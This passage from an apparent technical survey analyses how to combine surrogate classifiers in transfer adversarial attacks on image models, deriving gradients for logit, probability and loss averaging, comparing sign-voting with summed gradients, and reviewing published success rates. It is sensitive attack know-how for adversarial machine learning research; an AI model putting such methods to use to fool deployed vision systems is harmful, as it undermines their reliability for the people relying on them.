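Let $l_k$ be the logits of surrogate $k$, $p_k$ its probabilities and $J_k$ its cross-entropy loss. The weights $w_k$ are non-negative and sum to one, and are usually equal. The three ensemble losses are:

$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_k w_k \, p_{k,y}$$

$$J_{\text{logit}} = -\log q_y, \qquad q = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k \, l_k\Big)$$

$$J_{\text{loss}} = \sum_k w_k J_k = -\sum_k w_k \log p_{k,y}$$

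Earlier work averaged the surrogates' probabilities. Dong and colleagues proposed averaging logits instead, reasoning that logits preserve more detail about each network's output. Cai and colleagues point out that averaging losses is the most general of the three methods, because it also works for tasks such as object detection, where the surrogates' outputs may not match up class by class.

### The three gradients

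For a single network, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_c (p_c - \mathbb{1}_{c=y}) \, \nabla_x l_c$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{c=y}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The numbers in brackets form the residual, which is the network's probabilities minus the label vector. Its entry for the true class is $-(1 - p_y)$, and the other entries are positive and sum to $1 - p_y$. This is why a confident network's gradient is usually tiny.

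The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so averaging losses is exactly the same as averaging the surrogates' raw gradients:

$$\nabla_x J_{\text{loss}} = \sum_k w_k \nabla_x J_k = \sum_k w_k \sum_c (p_{k,c} - \mathbb{1}_{c=y}) \, \nabla_x l_{k,c}$$

Each surrogate's contribution has its own residual. An attack that then takes the sign is sum-then-sign. (Taking each surrogate's sign before adding is a different rule and does not correspond to any of these three averages.)

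With averaged logits, one residual applies to all surrogates, because the loss depends only on the fused probabilities $q$:

$$\nabla_x J_{\text{logit}} = \sum_k w_k \sum_c (q_c - \mathbb{1}_{c=y}) \, \nabla_x l_{k,c}$$

This is still a sum over surrogates, but the terms are no longer the gradients of the surrogates' own losses. The shared residual also changes which wrong classes the attack pushes the image towards. Suppose two surrogates each give a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.5 for "dog", but the first gives "fox" 0.4 and "wolf" 0.1, while the second gives "fox" 0.1 and "wolf" 0.4. With averaged losses, the first surrogate's gradient mostly raises its logit for "fox" and the second's mostly raises its logit for "wolf". With averaged logits, the fused probabilities are 0.56 for "dog" and 0.22 each for "fox" and "wolf", so each surrogate's contribution raises the logits for "fox"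 and "wolf" equally.

For averaged probabilities, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x J_{\text{prob}} = \sum_k \frac{w_k \, p_{k,y}}{\sum_j w_j \, p_{j,y}} \, \nabla_x J_k$$

Averaging the surrogates' probabilities gives a weighted average of their loss gradients, with weights that change during the attack. Each surrogate's weight is proportional to the probability it currently assigns to the label.

### One surrogate fooled, the other not

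The following is derived from these formulas, not from experiments. For two equally weighted surrogates, A and B, the table compares how much their true-class logits contribute to the gradient, as the ratio of A's coefficient to B's.

| Label probability in A and B | Averaged losses | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 and 0.9 | 1 : 100 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 90 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 : 99 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
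| 0.99 and 0.0001 | 1 : 100 | 1 : 1 | 99 : 1 |

In an untargeted attack, the label is the true class. In the second row, A is still confidently correct and B is already fooled. With averaged losses, A's coefficient is proportional to 0.01 and B's to 0.99, so B gets nearly all the weight. If the two surrogates' logits are about equally sensitive to the pixels, B's gradient determines the sign of the combined gradient at almost every pixel. The attack then behaves much like an attack on B alone and loses the benefit of a second surrogate.

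In a targeted attack, the label is the class the attacker wants, so A, which gives that class a probability of 0.99, is now the fooled surrogate. Its residual is almost zero, so averaging losses produces a gradient that comes mostly from B, which is not yet fooled.

Averaging probabilities has the opposite weakness. The weighting in the third row suits an untargeted attack, because A is the surrogate that the attack has not yet fooled. In a targeted attack, the same rule concentrates on the surrogate that is already fooled. The problem can begin at the first step, since target classes usually start with tiny probabilities. Cai and colleagues report an average of about 0.000009 for the target classes in a standard set of images. If one surrogate starts at 0.0001 and another at 0.000001, averaging probabilities gives the first surrogate 100 times the weight of the second, whereas averaging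 losses weights them almost equally.

Averaging logits always gives both surrogates the same residual, which avoids the 1 : 99 imbalance in an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack, however, it cannot give more weight to the surrogate that is not yet fooled. Suppose there are only two classes, and the target class leads by 10 logits in A but trails by 4 in B. On average it leads by 3, so the fused probability is 0.95 and the attack looks nearly finished, although B gives the target class a probability of only 0.02.

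An exact relation between two of the losses points the same way. Let $G_c = \prod_k p_{k,c}^{w_k}$ be the weighted geometric mean of the surrogates' probabilities for class $c$. The fused probabilities are $q_c = G_c / \sum_j G_j$, which gives

$$J_{\text{logit}} = J_{\text{loss}} + \log \sum_c G_c$$

The last term is zero if the surrogates give identical probabilities and negative if they disagree. With averaged logits, disagreement therefore lowers the loss, which hinders an untargeted attack, since it maximises the loss, but can help a targeted attack, which minimises it. This is undesirable for a targeted attack meant to find a weakness the surrogates share.

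The ratios compare only the residuals, so a surrogate whose logits are more sensitive to pixel changes can still contribute more under any of the three rules.

### The 2017 comparison

Dong and colleagues tested the three rules with untargeted attacks on four networks, using three as surrogates and holding out each in turn. They weighted the surrogates equally and kept the other settings from their single-surrogate tests. The table gives the success rates, in percent, on the held-out network.

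| Held-out network | Attack | Logits | Probabilities | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | FGSM | 45.7 | 42.7 | 42.2 |
| | MI-FGSM | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Inception v4 | FGSM | 39.9 | 36.5 | 36.2 |
| | MI-FGSM | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | FGSM | 38.8 | 35.8 | 35.2 |
| | MI-FGSM | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-152 | FGSM | 35.9 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| | MI-FGSM | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

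Averaging logits gave the best transfer in every row and in the four comparisons with I-FGSM. With MI-FGSM, it beat averaging losses by a mean of 6.2 points and averaging probabilities by a mean of 3.4.

These results fit the derivation. FGSM computes its only gradient at the clean image, which all the surrogates classify correctly. Averaging losses and averaging probabilities should then give similar weights, as in the first row of the ratio table, and their success rates with FGSM differ by at most 0.6 points. The two rules weight the surrogates differently once some are fooled and others are not. With MI-FGSM, averaging probabilities gives success rates 1.4 to 4.9 points higher than averaging losses.

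Success rates on the surrogates are also consistent with the idea that averaging losses neglects surrogates that are hard to fool. With MI-FGSM, the rates were at least 99.5% for averaged logits but 96.1% to 98.8% for averaged losses. These figures are for each ensemble as a whole, so they do not show whether a single surrogate was responsible for the difference. Dong and colleagues write that averaging logits also did best on the surrogates throughout, but with ResNet-152 held out, averaging probabilities was 0.2 to 0.3 points better for the two iterative attacks.

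Averaging logits equalises the size of the residuals and also makes the surrogates push towards the same wrong classes. Either effect could improve transfer, and the experiment does not separate them. All four networks also predate vision transformers, and three belong to the Inception family.

### The competition entries

For their winning untargeted entry in the NIPS competition, Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of eight surrogates, four of them adversarially trained. Seven had equal weights, and the eighth, an adversarially trained Inception v3, had a quarter of that weight. They ran MI-FGSM with the usual number of steps and decay factor.

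The team saw no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it aimed the targeted entry at networks that other teams were likely to use. For budgets below 8, the entry attacked two networks for 40 steps, weighting Inception v3 by 1/3 and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 by 2/3. For larger budgets, it attacked five networks for 20 steps, weighting these two by 4/11 each and the other three by 1/11 each.

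Sangxia Huang came second in both attack tracks by averaging losses, without momentum. According to the report by Kurakin and colleagues, the winning untargeted attack scored 78.2% against all defences and Huang's scored 77.7%. Against the defence that resisted each attack best, Huang's attack scored 34.1% and the winner's scored 13.6%. The targeted scores were 40.2% for the winners and 36.9% for Huang. These results do not show which way of averaging is better, because the entries also differed in their surrogates and step sizes, and Huang's untargeted attack randomly transformed the images.

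Huang noticed that once the attack had fooled the undefended networks, keeping them in the ensemble brought little benefit in later steps. He therefore chose by trial and error which networks to include at each step. Removing fooled networks might help an untargeted attack because their residuals make them dominate an average of losses.

FatFingers, the team that came third in the targeted track, compared averaged losses with averaged probabilities in targeted attacks and found that losses generally worked better for the same number of steps. It justified the choice with Jensen's inequality, which implies that

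$$J_{\text{prob}} \le J_{\text{loss}}$$

A targeted attack minimises the loss, so lowering $J_{\text{loss}}$ also lowers the upper bound on $J_{\text{prob}}$. This argument does not apply to untargeted attacks, because raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the quantity it bounds. For example, if two surrogates give the true class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the averaged loss is 2.31 and the loss of the averaged probabilities is 0.69. Lowering the second probability to 0.0001 doubles the averaged loss to 4.61, but the loss of the averaged probabilities only rises to 0.70, because the first surrogate still gives the true class a probability of 0.99.

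### A later result in favour of losses

Cai and colleagues used a weighted ensemble of surrogates to attack a target they could query. Their attack starts with equal weights, tries the resulting image on the target and then adjusts one weight at a time according to the target's response. In the supplement to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, they report that averaging losses fooled the target about as often as, or more often than, averaging logits or probabilities. They cite the earlier claim that logits are best but do not follow it.

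The two experiments have little in common:

| | Dong and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Untargeted | Targeted |
| Surrogates | 3 | 20 |
| Held-out target | Each of four networks in turn | VGG-19 |
| Images | 1,000 | 100 |
| Attack | FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM | PGD without momentum |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Mainly a margin loss |
| Surrogate weights | Equal | Adjusted by querying the target |

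Switching between targeted and untargeted attacks could by itself reverse the ranking, because averaging losses gives more weight to resistant surrogates in a targeted attack and to fooled ones in an untargeted attack. The FatFingers team also used targeted attacks, and its result is consistent with this, although it did not test logits.

The margin loss may also matter. It is the logit of the strongest rival class minus the logit of the target class, held constant once the target class leads by a chosen margin. Its gradient has coefficients of 1 and −1 on these two logits until the surrogate reaches the margin, and zero after that. Averaging margin losses therefore gives coefficients of the same size to every surrogate that has not reached the margin, while the others stop contributing to the gradient. If the attack averages logits instead, all surrogates stop contributing once the average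 reaches the margin, even if some are not yet fooled. Cross-entropy performed similarly to the margin loss in the supplement, so the choice of loss is probably not the whole explanation.

The weights given to the surrogates also affect the success rate, which makes the combination rules harder to compare. With 20 surrogates and equal weights, 54% of targeted attacks on VGG-19 succeeded at the first attempt, and adjusting the weights over 50 queries raised this to 96%. A rule that works well after such adjustment may not be the best for an attacker who cannot query the target.

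The 2017 experiment supports averaging logits for untargeted cross-entropy attacks with a few surrogates. The 2022 experiment gives weaker support, from 100 images and one target, for averaging losses in targeted attacks. Neither result gives a general ranking. An experiment that changed only the attack's goal would show whether the goal explains why the rankings reversed.

### Overfitting to the ensemble

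Many later attacks average logits by default. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* chooses this method for its simplicity and effectiveness. In *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) cite the 2017 comparison as confirmation that logits are better, but argue that any plain average can overfit to the ensemble. For a sample image, they found very low cosine similarity between the signs of different networks' gradients. Large differences between the surrogates could explain this, but so could noise, if it left most gradient entries without a reliable sign.

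Their attack, SVRE, computes the ensemble gradient $g^{\text{ens}}$ at the current image $x_t$ and then takes a series of trial steps. At each trial image $\tilde{x}$, it picks one surrogate $k$ at random and computes

$$\tilde{g} = \nabla_x J_k(\tilde{x}, y) - \nabla_x J_k(x_t, y) + g^{\text{ens}}$$

The last two terms correct for the difference between surrogate $k$'s gradient and the ensemble's gradient at $x_t$. SVRE accumulates the corrected gradients in a momentum buffer, discards the trial images and uses the buffer to update the real image.

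With MI-FGSM, this raised average success from 84.1% to 93.6% on ordinary held-out networks and from 44.0% to 54.2% on adversarially trained networks. With four surrogates, it required nine times as many gradients. The extra computation alone does not explain the gain, because running the ordinary ensemble attack for more steps made it transfer less well.

Xiong and colleagues justify SVRE by calling $\tilde{g}$ an unbiased estimate of the ensemble gradient. This is correct when the attack averages losses, because $g^{\text{ens}}$ is then the mean of the surrogates' gradients at $x_t$ and the last two terms of $\tilde{g}$ cancel on average. When the attack averages logits, $g^{\text{ens}}$ contains the shared residual and generally differs from that mean, so the terms do not cancel. Their baseline averages logits, and if SVRE did the same in the experiments, it succeeded even though its gradient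 estimate was generally biased.

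## How taking signs model by model can let one surrogate decide the update

Averaging losses, logits or probabilities gives one combined gradient, and the attack then takes its sign. An attacker can instead take the sign of each surrogate's gradient before adding them. This gives every surrogate equal weight at every pixel, however large its gradient. The resulting update can still nearly match that of a single surrogate, in which case the total loss rises less than it could.

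### The aggregation rules

Write $g_k$ for the gradient of surrogate $k$'s loss at the current image, and $K$ for the number of surrogates. Sum-then-sign adds the raw gradients and takes one sign at the end:

$$d = \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\Big)$$

An ordinary ensemble attack that averages losses combines the surrogates' gradients before taking the sign. People sometimes call this a raw-gradient sum, which is easy to misread because the update still consists of signs. Some updates, such as the raw gradient descent of Yang and colleagues, don't take signs at all. How to combine the gradients is a separate choice from whether to take the sign of the result.

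Sign-then-sum takes the sign of each surrogate's gradient and averages the signs:

$$A = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{sign}(g_k)$$

Taking a final sign makes the step $\alpha \cdot \text{sign}(A)$, which is a majority vote at each pixel. Otherwise the step is $\alpha A$. With three surrogates, a pixel then moves by $\alpha$ if they all agree and by $\alpha/3$ if they split two to one. An even number of surrogates can tie, and a tied pixel does not move. If the signs were random and independent, with equal odds of plus and minus, four surrogates would tie at 37.5% of the pixels and eight at 27%.

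Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, compared sum-then-sign with the vote and with a stricter rule that moves a pixel only if all surrogates agree. With coin-toss signs, three surrogates would agree at 25% of the pixels and five at only 6%, and the strict rule did indeed become less effective as the ensemble grew. (The printed formula for it multiplies by the sign twice, so it would move every unanimous pixel up, including those that all surrogates would move down. The text describes the sensible version.)

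An attacker can also take the surrogates in turn, taking a sign step on the first, then computing a new gradient and taking a sign step on the second, and so on. If the gradients did not change between these steps and no pixel reached the edge of its budget, $K$ steps of size $\alpha/K$ would add up to $\alpha A$. In practice, each step changes the image at which the attack computes the next gradient.

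### Why summing first gives the largest total gain

For a small step $d$, the sum of the surrogates' losses rises by approximately

$$\sum_k g_k \cdot d = G \cdot d = \sum_i G_i d_i, \qquad G = \sum_k g_k$$

This is the single-surrogate problem again, with $G$ in place of the gradient, so the best step is again the sign step:

$$\max_{\|d\|_\infty \le \alpha} \sum_k g_k \cdot d = \alpha \|G\|_1 \quad \text{at} \quad d = \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(G)$$

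which is sum-then-sign. If the vote goes the other way at some pixel, it gives up $2\alpha|G_i|$ there. It can equal sum-then-sign on this measure but never beat it, and the same is true of every other rule that respects the step limit.

The vote instead maximises $\sum_k \text{sign}(g_k) \cdot d$, which amounts to maximising how often a pixel moves the way a surrogate's gradient points. In a single small step, it can do better than sum-then-sign only on a goal other than the summed loss, such as fooling as many surrogates as possible or fooling a held-out target.

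### Three surrogates and three pixels

Take three surrogates whose gradients at three pixels are

$$g_1 = (0.9, 0.5, -0.2), \qquad g_2 = (-0.1, 0.4, -0.3), \qquad g_3 = (-0.1, -0.2, 0.1)$$

The gradients sum to $(0.7, 0.7, -0.4)$, and their signs sum to $(-1, 1, -1)$. The first entry of the sign sum is negative because surrogates 2 and 3 have negative gradients at that pixel, while surrogate 1 has a positive one. The table gives the linearised gain in each surrogate's loss, with steps and gains in units of $\alpha$.

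| Rule | Step | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 | Surrogate 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-then-sign | (1, 1, −1) | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| Vote | (−1, 1, −1) | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Averaged signs, no final sign | (−0.33, 0.33, −0.33) | −0.07 | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Sign-free sum, largest change α | (1, 1, −0.57) | 1.51 | 0.47 | −0.36 | 1.63 |
| Unanimous pixels only | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

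The vote gives the same step that surrogate 2 would choose alone. This step raises only surrogate 2's loss and lowers the other two, while sum-then-sign raises two of the three losses. The whole difference in the total comes from the first pixel, where the vote's contribution is $2 \times 0.7 = 1.4$ lower.

So although the vote counts surrogates, it does not necessarily raise the loss of more of them. At the first pixel, moving down raises the losses of surrogates 2 and 3 by just 0.1 each and lowers surrogate 1's loss by 0.9, while moving up would raise only surrogate 1's loss. Surrogate 3's loss then falls by more than 0.1 at the other two pixels, where it is in the minority.

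The example is weaker evidence of domination than it seems, though. Sum-then-sign also copies one surrogate here, since $(+, +, -)$ is the sign of $g_1$, and with only three pixels a full match can easily happen by chance. If the signs of three surrogates were independent coin tosses, the vote would match a given surrogate at 75% of the pixels on average, and at all three pixels 42% of the time. On a photograph with 268,203 pixel values, the match would stay very close to 75%. For the vote to copy one surrogate across a whole image, something has to favour that surrogate consistently across the pixels.

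### The vote follows the median

In *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied training one network on several machines. They proved that with an odd number of voters, the majority sign is the sign of the median gradient entry, provided the median isn't zero. At the first pixel above, the entries are 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1, so the median is −0.1. It would still be −0.1 if surrogate 1's entry were 90.

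Their illustration has three machines whose loss functions are $(x - a)^2/2$ with $a = 1$, 2 and 10. If $x$ starts close to zero, the vote moves it up until the median gradient vanishes at $x = 2$. That is the minimum of the middle machine's function, so the vote ends where that machine would have ended alone. The average of the three functions has its minimum at $x = 4.33$.

The same functions, turned upside down, can represent three surrogates' losses at one pixel, with peaks at 1, 2 and 10. The vote stops at the second surrogate's peak, while small sum-then-sign steps move the pixel on to 4.33, where the total loss is higher. Whether that improves the attack depends on the target. A target that resembles the surrogates with peaks at 1 and 2 has a higher loss at 2 than at 4.33, so the third surrogate's gradient doesn't help against it.

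Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the vote may stop at a point where the average gradient is as large as the gap between the median and the mean. To fix this, they add random noise to each gradient before the vote. Noise is more likely to flip the sign of a small entry than a large one, so the noisy vote begins to reflect magnitudes. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the vote at the first pixel of the example would go up in 62% of steps instead of never, but it would still go down in the other 38%.

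### Similar surrogates vote as a bloc

Suppose that the gradients of two of three surrogates have the same sign at 90% of the pixels, and that the third surrogate's signs are unrelated to theirs. The third can change the outcome of the vote only at the 10% of pixels where the other two disagree. The vote then matches each of the two similar surrogates at 95% of the pixels and the third at 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

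A raw sum also counts the similar surrogates twice, but a large entry in the third surrogate's gradient can still outweigh them. If all three gradients have the same scale and follow a bell curve, the sign of the sum matches that of the similar surrogates at 84% of the pixels and that of the third at 65%. Adding another near-copy would worsen the imbalance under both rules. With three near-copies among five surrogates, one network practically decides the vote.

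Ensembles do contain near-copies. Ravikumar and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initialisation. On average, 90% of the PGD examples that fooled one network also fooled another, and this rose to 98% when they trained the networks with Adam, a different training algorithm. For VGG-11, an older convolutional design, the rate was 59%. These figures measure transfer, not agreement between gradient signs, but they suggest that a model trained from a new random seed can add a vote without adding much independent information.

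### A fooled surrogate keeps its vote

In a targeted attack, a surrogate that is already fooled usually has little influence on a raw sum of gradients, because its own gradient is tiny. If the attack takes the sign of each model's gradient before summing, that surrogate has as much influence as it did before it was fooled.

Suppose two of three surrogates give the target class a probability of 0.99 and the third gives it 0.01. If their logits are equally sensitive to the pixels and their gradient signs are unrelated, sum-then-sign matches the third surrogate's sign at more than 99% of the pixels. The vote matches it at only 75%, and matches each fooled surrogate's sign just as often, although their target probabilities can barely rise. If the two fooled surrogates are near-copies whose signs agree at 90% of the pixels, the vote matches the third surrogate's sign at only 55%.

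Equal votes are more helpful in an untargeted attack than in a targeted one, where they can be a handicap. In an untargeted attack, the fooled surrogate tends to have the larger gradient, and equal votes keep it from outweighing a surrogate that still classifies the image correctly.

### A buffer of signs favours the steady surrogate

Momentum adds another way for one surrogate to decide the update. Suppose the attack takes each surrogate's sign at every step and adds these signs to the momentum buffer. Surrogate A has a gradient entry of +0.01 at some pixel in four successive steps, while surrogate B's entries there are −0.9, +0.1, −0.8 and +0.1. With a decay factor of 1 and no normalisation, the buffers develop as follows:

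| Step | A | B | Buffer of raw gradients | Buffer of signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.01 | −0.9 | −0.89 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.01 | +0.1 | −0.78 | 2 |
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.8 | −1.57 | 2 |
| 4 | +0.01 | +0.1 | −1.46 | 4 |

B's four signs cancel, leaving only A's, so the pixel moves up from the second step on. The raw buffer is negative throughout. Averaged over the four steps, moving up gains 0.01 per unit on A and loses 0.375 per unit on B.

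In the noise model for momentum, A's unchanging sign is reliable, but A's loss hardly responds to this pixel. A held-out target that resembled A and B equally would on average have a higher loss if the pixel moved down.

The order of accumulating gradients and taking signs also matters. In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, each machine keeps its own buffer of raw gradients and votes with the sign of that buffer. With this method, B's buffer would be −0.9, −0.8, −1.6 and −1.5, so B would vote against A at every step. Two surrogates would tie, and a third would decide. An attacker who prefers voting can avoid this problem by accumulating first and taking signs afterwards, but must store one buffer for each surrogate.

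### The last step at the edge of the budget

When the attack applies the surrogates one at a time, clipping can make the update depend on their order. For example, suppose a pixel with an original value of 120 and a budget of 16 has already risen to 136, the highest permitted value. Each surrogate's step is 4 levels. The gradients of A and B are positive, and that of C is negative.

| Order | After the first step | After the second | After the third |
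|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 136 | 136 | 132 |
| C, A, B | 132 | 136 | 136 |

In the order A, B, C, the clip cancels both upward steps in the first round and only C's downward step takes effect, so the pixel ends at 132 even though two of the three steps are upward. A majority vote would have kept it at 136. Later rounds also end at 132, because A brings the pixel back to 136, the clip cancels B's step, and C lowers it again.

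The effect occurs only in pixels whose perturbation is at or near the limit $\epsilon$, and it is no larger than the steps taken there. It disappears if the attack starts from the clean image and divides the budget evenly over all the steps, so that each step is $\epsilon/(TK)$ for $T$ rounds and $K$ surrogates. If the attack instead takes a step of $\epsilon/T$ on every surrogate, it can reach the limit after $T/K$ rounds and stay there for the remaining rounds.

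### The case for voting

The argument for majority voting comes mainly from distributed training, where many machines compute gradients for the same network on different data. Sending only signs cuts communication by a factor of 32. *Sign-SGD via Parameter-Free Optimization* (Medyakov, Stanko and colleagues, 2025) still presents the vote as the way to combine the machines' signs. An attacker who has all the surrogates at hand gains nothing from shorter messages, but the vote also limits the influence of any single voter, and that advantage carries over.

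One machine that sends an infinite gradient ruins a sum of gradients, but it has only one vote if the machines vote on signs. *signSGD with Majority Vote* proves that training still converges if fewer than half of the machines rescale, randomise or invert their gradients, as long as they do so without first looking at them. If a fraction $a$ of the machines misbehaves, the noise term in the convergence bound grows by a factor of $1/(1 - 2a)$, which is 2 for a quarter of them and 5 for two fifths. The surrogate most like a machine that randomises its signs is probably a network with gradient masking, whose gradients are useless to the attacker.

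The other theoretical argument is that errors cancel. Suppose each surrogate has the right sign at a pixel with probability $p > 1/2$, and that the surrogates err independently. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent variables, then gives

$$P(\text{vote wrong}) \le \exp\big(-2K(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2\big)$$

so the bound falls exponentially with the number of surrogates. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, use this inequality to justify a vote among training examples.

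The exponential makes less difference than one might expect for the ensembles that attackers use. The table gives the percentage chance of a wrong sign for $p = 0.6$. The last column assumes that the surrogates' errors follow a bell curve of the same width.

| Surrogates | Hoeffding's limit for the vote | Vote | Sum-then-sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 94 | 35 | 33 |
| 9 | 84 | 27 | 22 |
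| 25 | 61 | 15 | 10 |
| 101 | 13 | 2 | 0.5 |

With three surrogates, the vote lowers the error from 40% to 35%. At a weak pixel, where $p$ is only 0.51, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error below 5% only with about 15,000 surrogates. The convergence bound for majority-vote training likewise improves only with the square root of the number of machines, because many entries are weak and each vote on them is barely more reliable than a coin flip.

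Sum-then-sign does better than the vote in every row after the first because it also uses the magnitudes, which are informative under these assumptions. For a large ensemble and a weak signal, the vote needs about 57% more surrogates to reach the same error. The vote does better when there are outliers. If one of nine surrogates has errors ten times as large as the others, sum-then-sign's error rises from 22% to 41%, while the vote's rises only from 27% to 29%.

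The dispute is over whether an unusually large gradient entry is genuine or an artefact of one badly scaled surrogate. *signSGD with Majority Vote* gives the example of a noisy gradient that equals +50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is +4.1, but its sign is negative nine times out of ten. Majority voting correctly discards the +50 if it is an artefact, but if it is genuine, the vote goes the wrong way, and adding voters makes this more likely. The convergence proof rules out such skewed noise by assuming that the noise is symmetric with a single peak. That assumption is reasonable for gradients averaged over a batch of training examples, and the paper reports distributions close to it when training a ResNet-18. It is much less obviously reasonable for a handful of networks with different architectures.

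### Are the surrogates' errors independent?

When several machines train one network, drawing random batches makes their errors largely independent. Surrogates usually learn from the same photographs and often have related architectures, so their errors are not independent.

For transfer, the two conditions behind Hoeffding's inequality are in tension. Suppose that the held-out target is a network of the same general kind as the surrogates, and that any two of these networks have the same gradient sign at 55% of the pixels. Each surrogate is then right about the target's sign at 55% of the pixels. If the surrogates erred independently, two of them would agree, by both being right or both being wrong, at $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 50.5\%$ of the pixels. But by assumption they agree at 55%, so their errors must coincide more often than independent errors would.

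The overlap between gradients keeps the error above a minimum, however many surrogates vote. In the earlier model, each network's gradient has a shared part and a part of its own. If both parts are normally distributed and pairs of networks agree on 55% of signs, one surrogate has the wrong sign for the target at 45% of the pixels, and a vote among infinitely many surrogates is still wrong at 37%. The surrogates' own parts cancel, but the target also has a part of its own, which no surrogate contains. Hoeffding's inequality would have given an error of zero. Sum-then-sign has the same minimum error, so this result doesn't favor either rule, but neither should be expected to give the exponential improvement.

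Measurements of real gradients are scarce. The very low cosine similarity that Xiong and colleagues found between the signs of different networks' gradients comes from a single image. For vectors of signs, the cosine is the share of pixels that match minus the share that differ, so agreement at 55% of the pixels would give a cosine of 0.10. If the target is as unlike the surrogates as they are unlike one another, a cosine near zero means that each surrogate predicts the target's sign hardly better than chance. In that case the other condition fails, even if the low cosine suggests independence.

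There is also indirect evidence of shared errors. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ensemble attacks did consistently well against convolutional networks, but their results against transformers varied more. Convolutional surrogates would produce this pattern if they shared peculiarities that other architectures lack. Zhang, Yao and Wang mapped which parts of a bird photograph most influenced several networks. Most of the networks relied on the head, while MobileNet gave more weight to the body and the transformer ViT to the background. This is a single image, and such maps do not show gradient signs, but the overlap is hard to reconcile with surrogates that err independently.

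### What experiments have tested

No published transfer experiment seems to isolate any of these mechanisms. Such an experiment would have to keep the surrogates, the loss and the steps fixed and change only whether the attack takes signs before or after adding the gradients. The constructed examples prove that bloc voting, fooled surrogates with full votes, buffers of signs and decisive last steps can happen, but not how often they do or how much they reduce transfer.

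Ravikumar and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two orders and found that the vote did better. At a budget of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, or 2.6 levels out of 255, its success rate was up to 1.56 times that of sum-then-sign. They attribute the difference to one network's large gradient dominating the raw sum. The other attacks came close to the vote at budgets of about 0.03 and above, a range that includes the usual transfer budget of about 0.06.

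This was a white-box test in which the attacker had the gradients of every network in the target ensemble. The ensemble classified images by majority vote, so the attack generally had to fool more than half of its members, and raising the loss of only one did little to help. For a goal like this, voting on signs can beat sum-then-sign without contradicting the optimality proof. We can infer little from this result about attacks on a held-out network.

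Rinaldi and colleagues also found that a vote worked better than the sign of the mean, on every dataset and at every scaling they tried. But they were transferring fine-tuning from one pre-trained model to another, and their votes came from the gradients of individual training examples on a single network. One example with an extreme gradient can easily distort the mean of such gradients.

The closest evidence on transfer comes from attacks that use the surrogates one after another. Zhang, Yao and Wang ran MI-FGSM on four convolutional surrogates and tested on two other convolutional networks and two transformers. Averaging logits was the best of the rules that attack all surrogates at once, with a success rate of 82.3%. Attacking the surrogates one after another succeeded on 85.2% of images. In the paper's table, shuffling the order in every iteration raised this to 87.8%, a gain of 2.6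 points, although the text gives the gain as 1.6 points.

Shuffling the surrogates would help if a fixed order favoured the one that always comes last. Zhang, Yao and Wang attribute the gain instead to less overfitting to the characteristics of individual networks. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not track which pixels reached the edge of the budget. The sequential attack's advantage also does not show that separate signs are better than a common one. The attack may have updated the image more often, and MI-FGSM takes the sign of a momentum buffer, which here presumably mixed gradients from all four surrogates.

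The same study also tried gradient alignment, which reduces conflicts between surrogates without voting. It compares each surrogate's gradient with the mean of the others, removes any component that points against that mean, then adds the gradients and takes the sign of the sum. This raised the success rate by 1.3 to 1.9 points for the three ways of attacking all surrogates at once. In the three-surrogate example, the method would adjust the conflicting gradients of surrogates 1 and 3, but the final signs would stay the same because surrogate 1's entry of 0.9 would still determine the sign at the first pixel.

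## How a raw sum can also be dominated, and what normalising and weighting do

When an attack adds raw gradients, a surrogate with a much larger gradient than the others can determine the sign of the sum at nearly every pixel. Ravikumar and colleagues call this gradient domination and vote on signs to avoid it. Dividing each gradient by its own norm before adding also removes the advantage of size, and it keeps the differences between pixels that voting discards. But it gives a useless gradient as much weight as a good one.

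### How large the difference has to be

Suppose three surrogates have unrelated gradients whose entries follow a bell curve, and one gradient is larger than the other two. The table gives the percentage of pixels at which sum-then-sign agrees with each surrogate.

| Size of the largest gradient relative to each of the others | Agreement with the largest | Agreement with each of the others |
|---|---|---|
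| 1 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| 3 | 86.0 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 95.5 | 53.2 |
| 100 | 99.5 | 50.3 |

At a ratio of 10, the two smaller gradients have almost no effect on the sum. Much larger ratios can easily occur in an untargeted attack that averages losses, because a fooled surrogate's residual can be about 100 times as large as that of a surrogate still confident in the true class.

### The evidence for gradient domination

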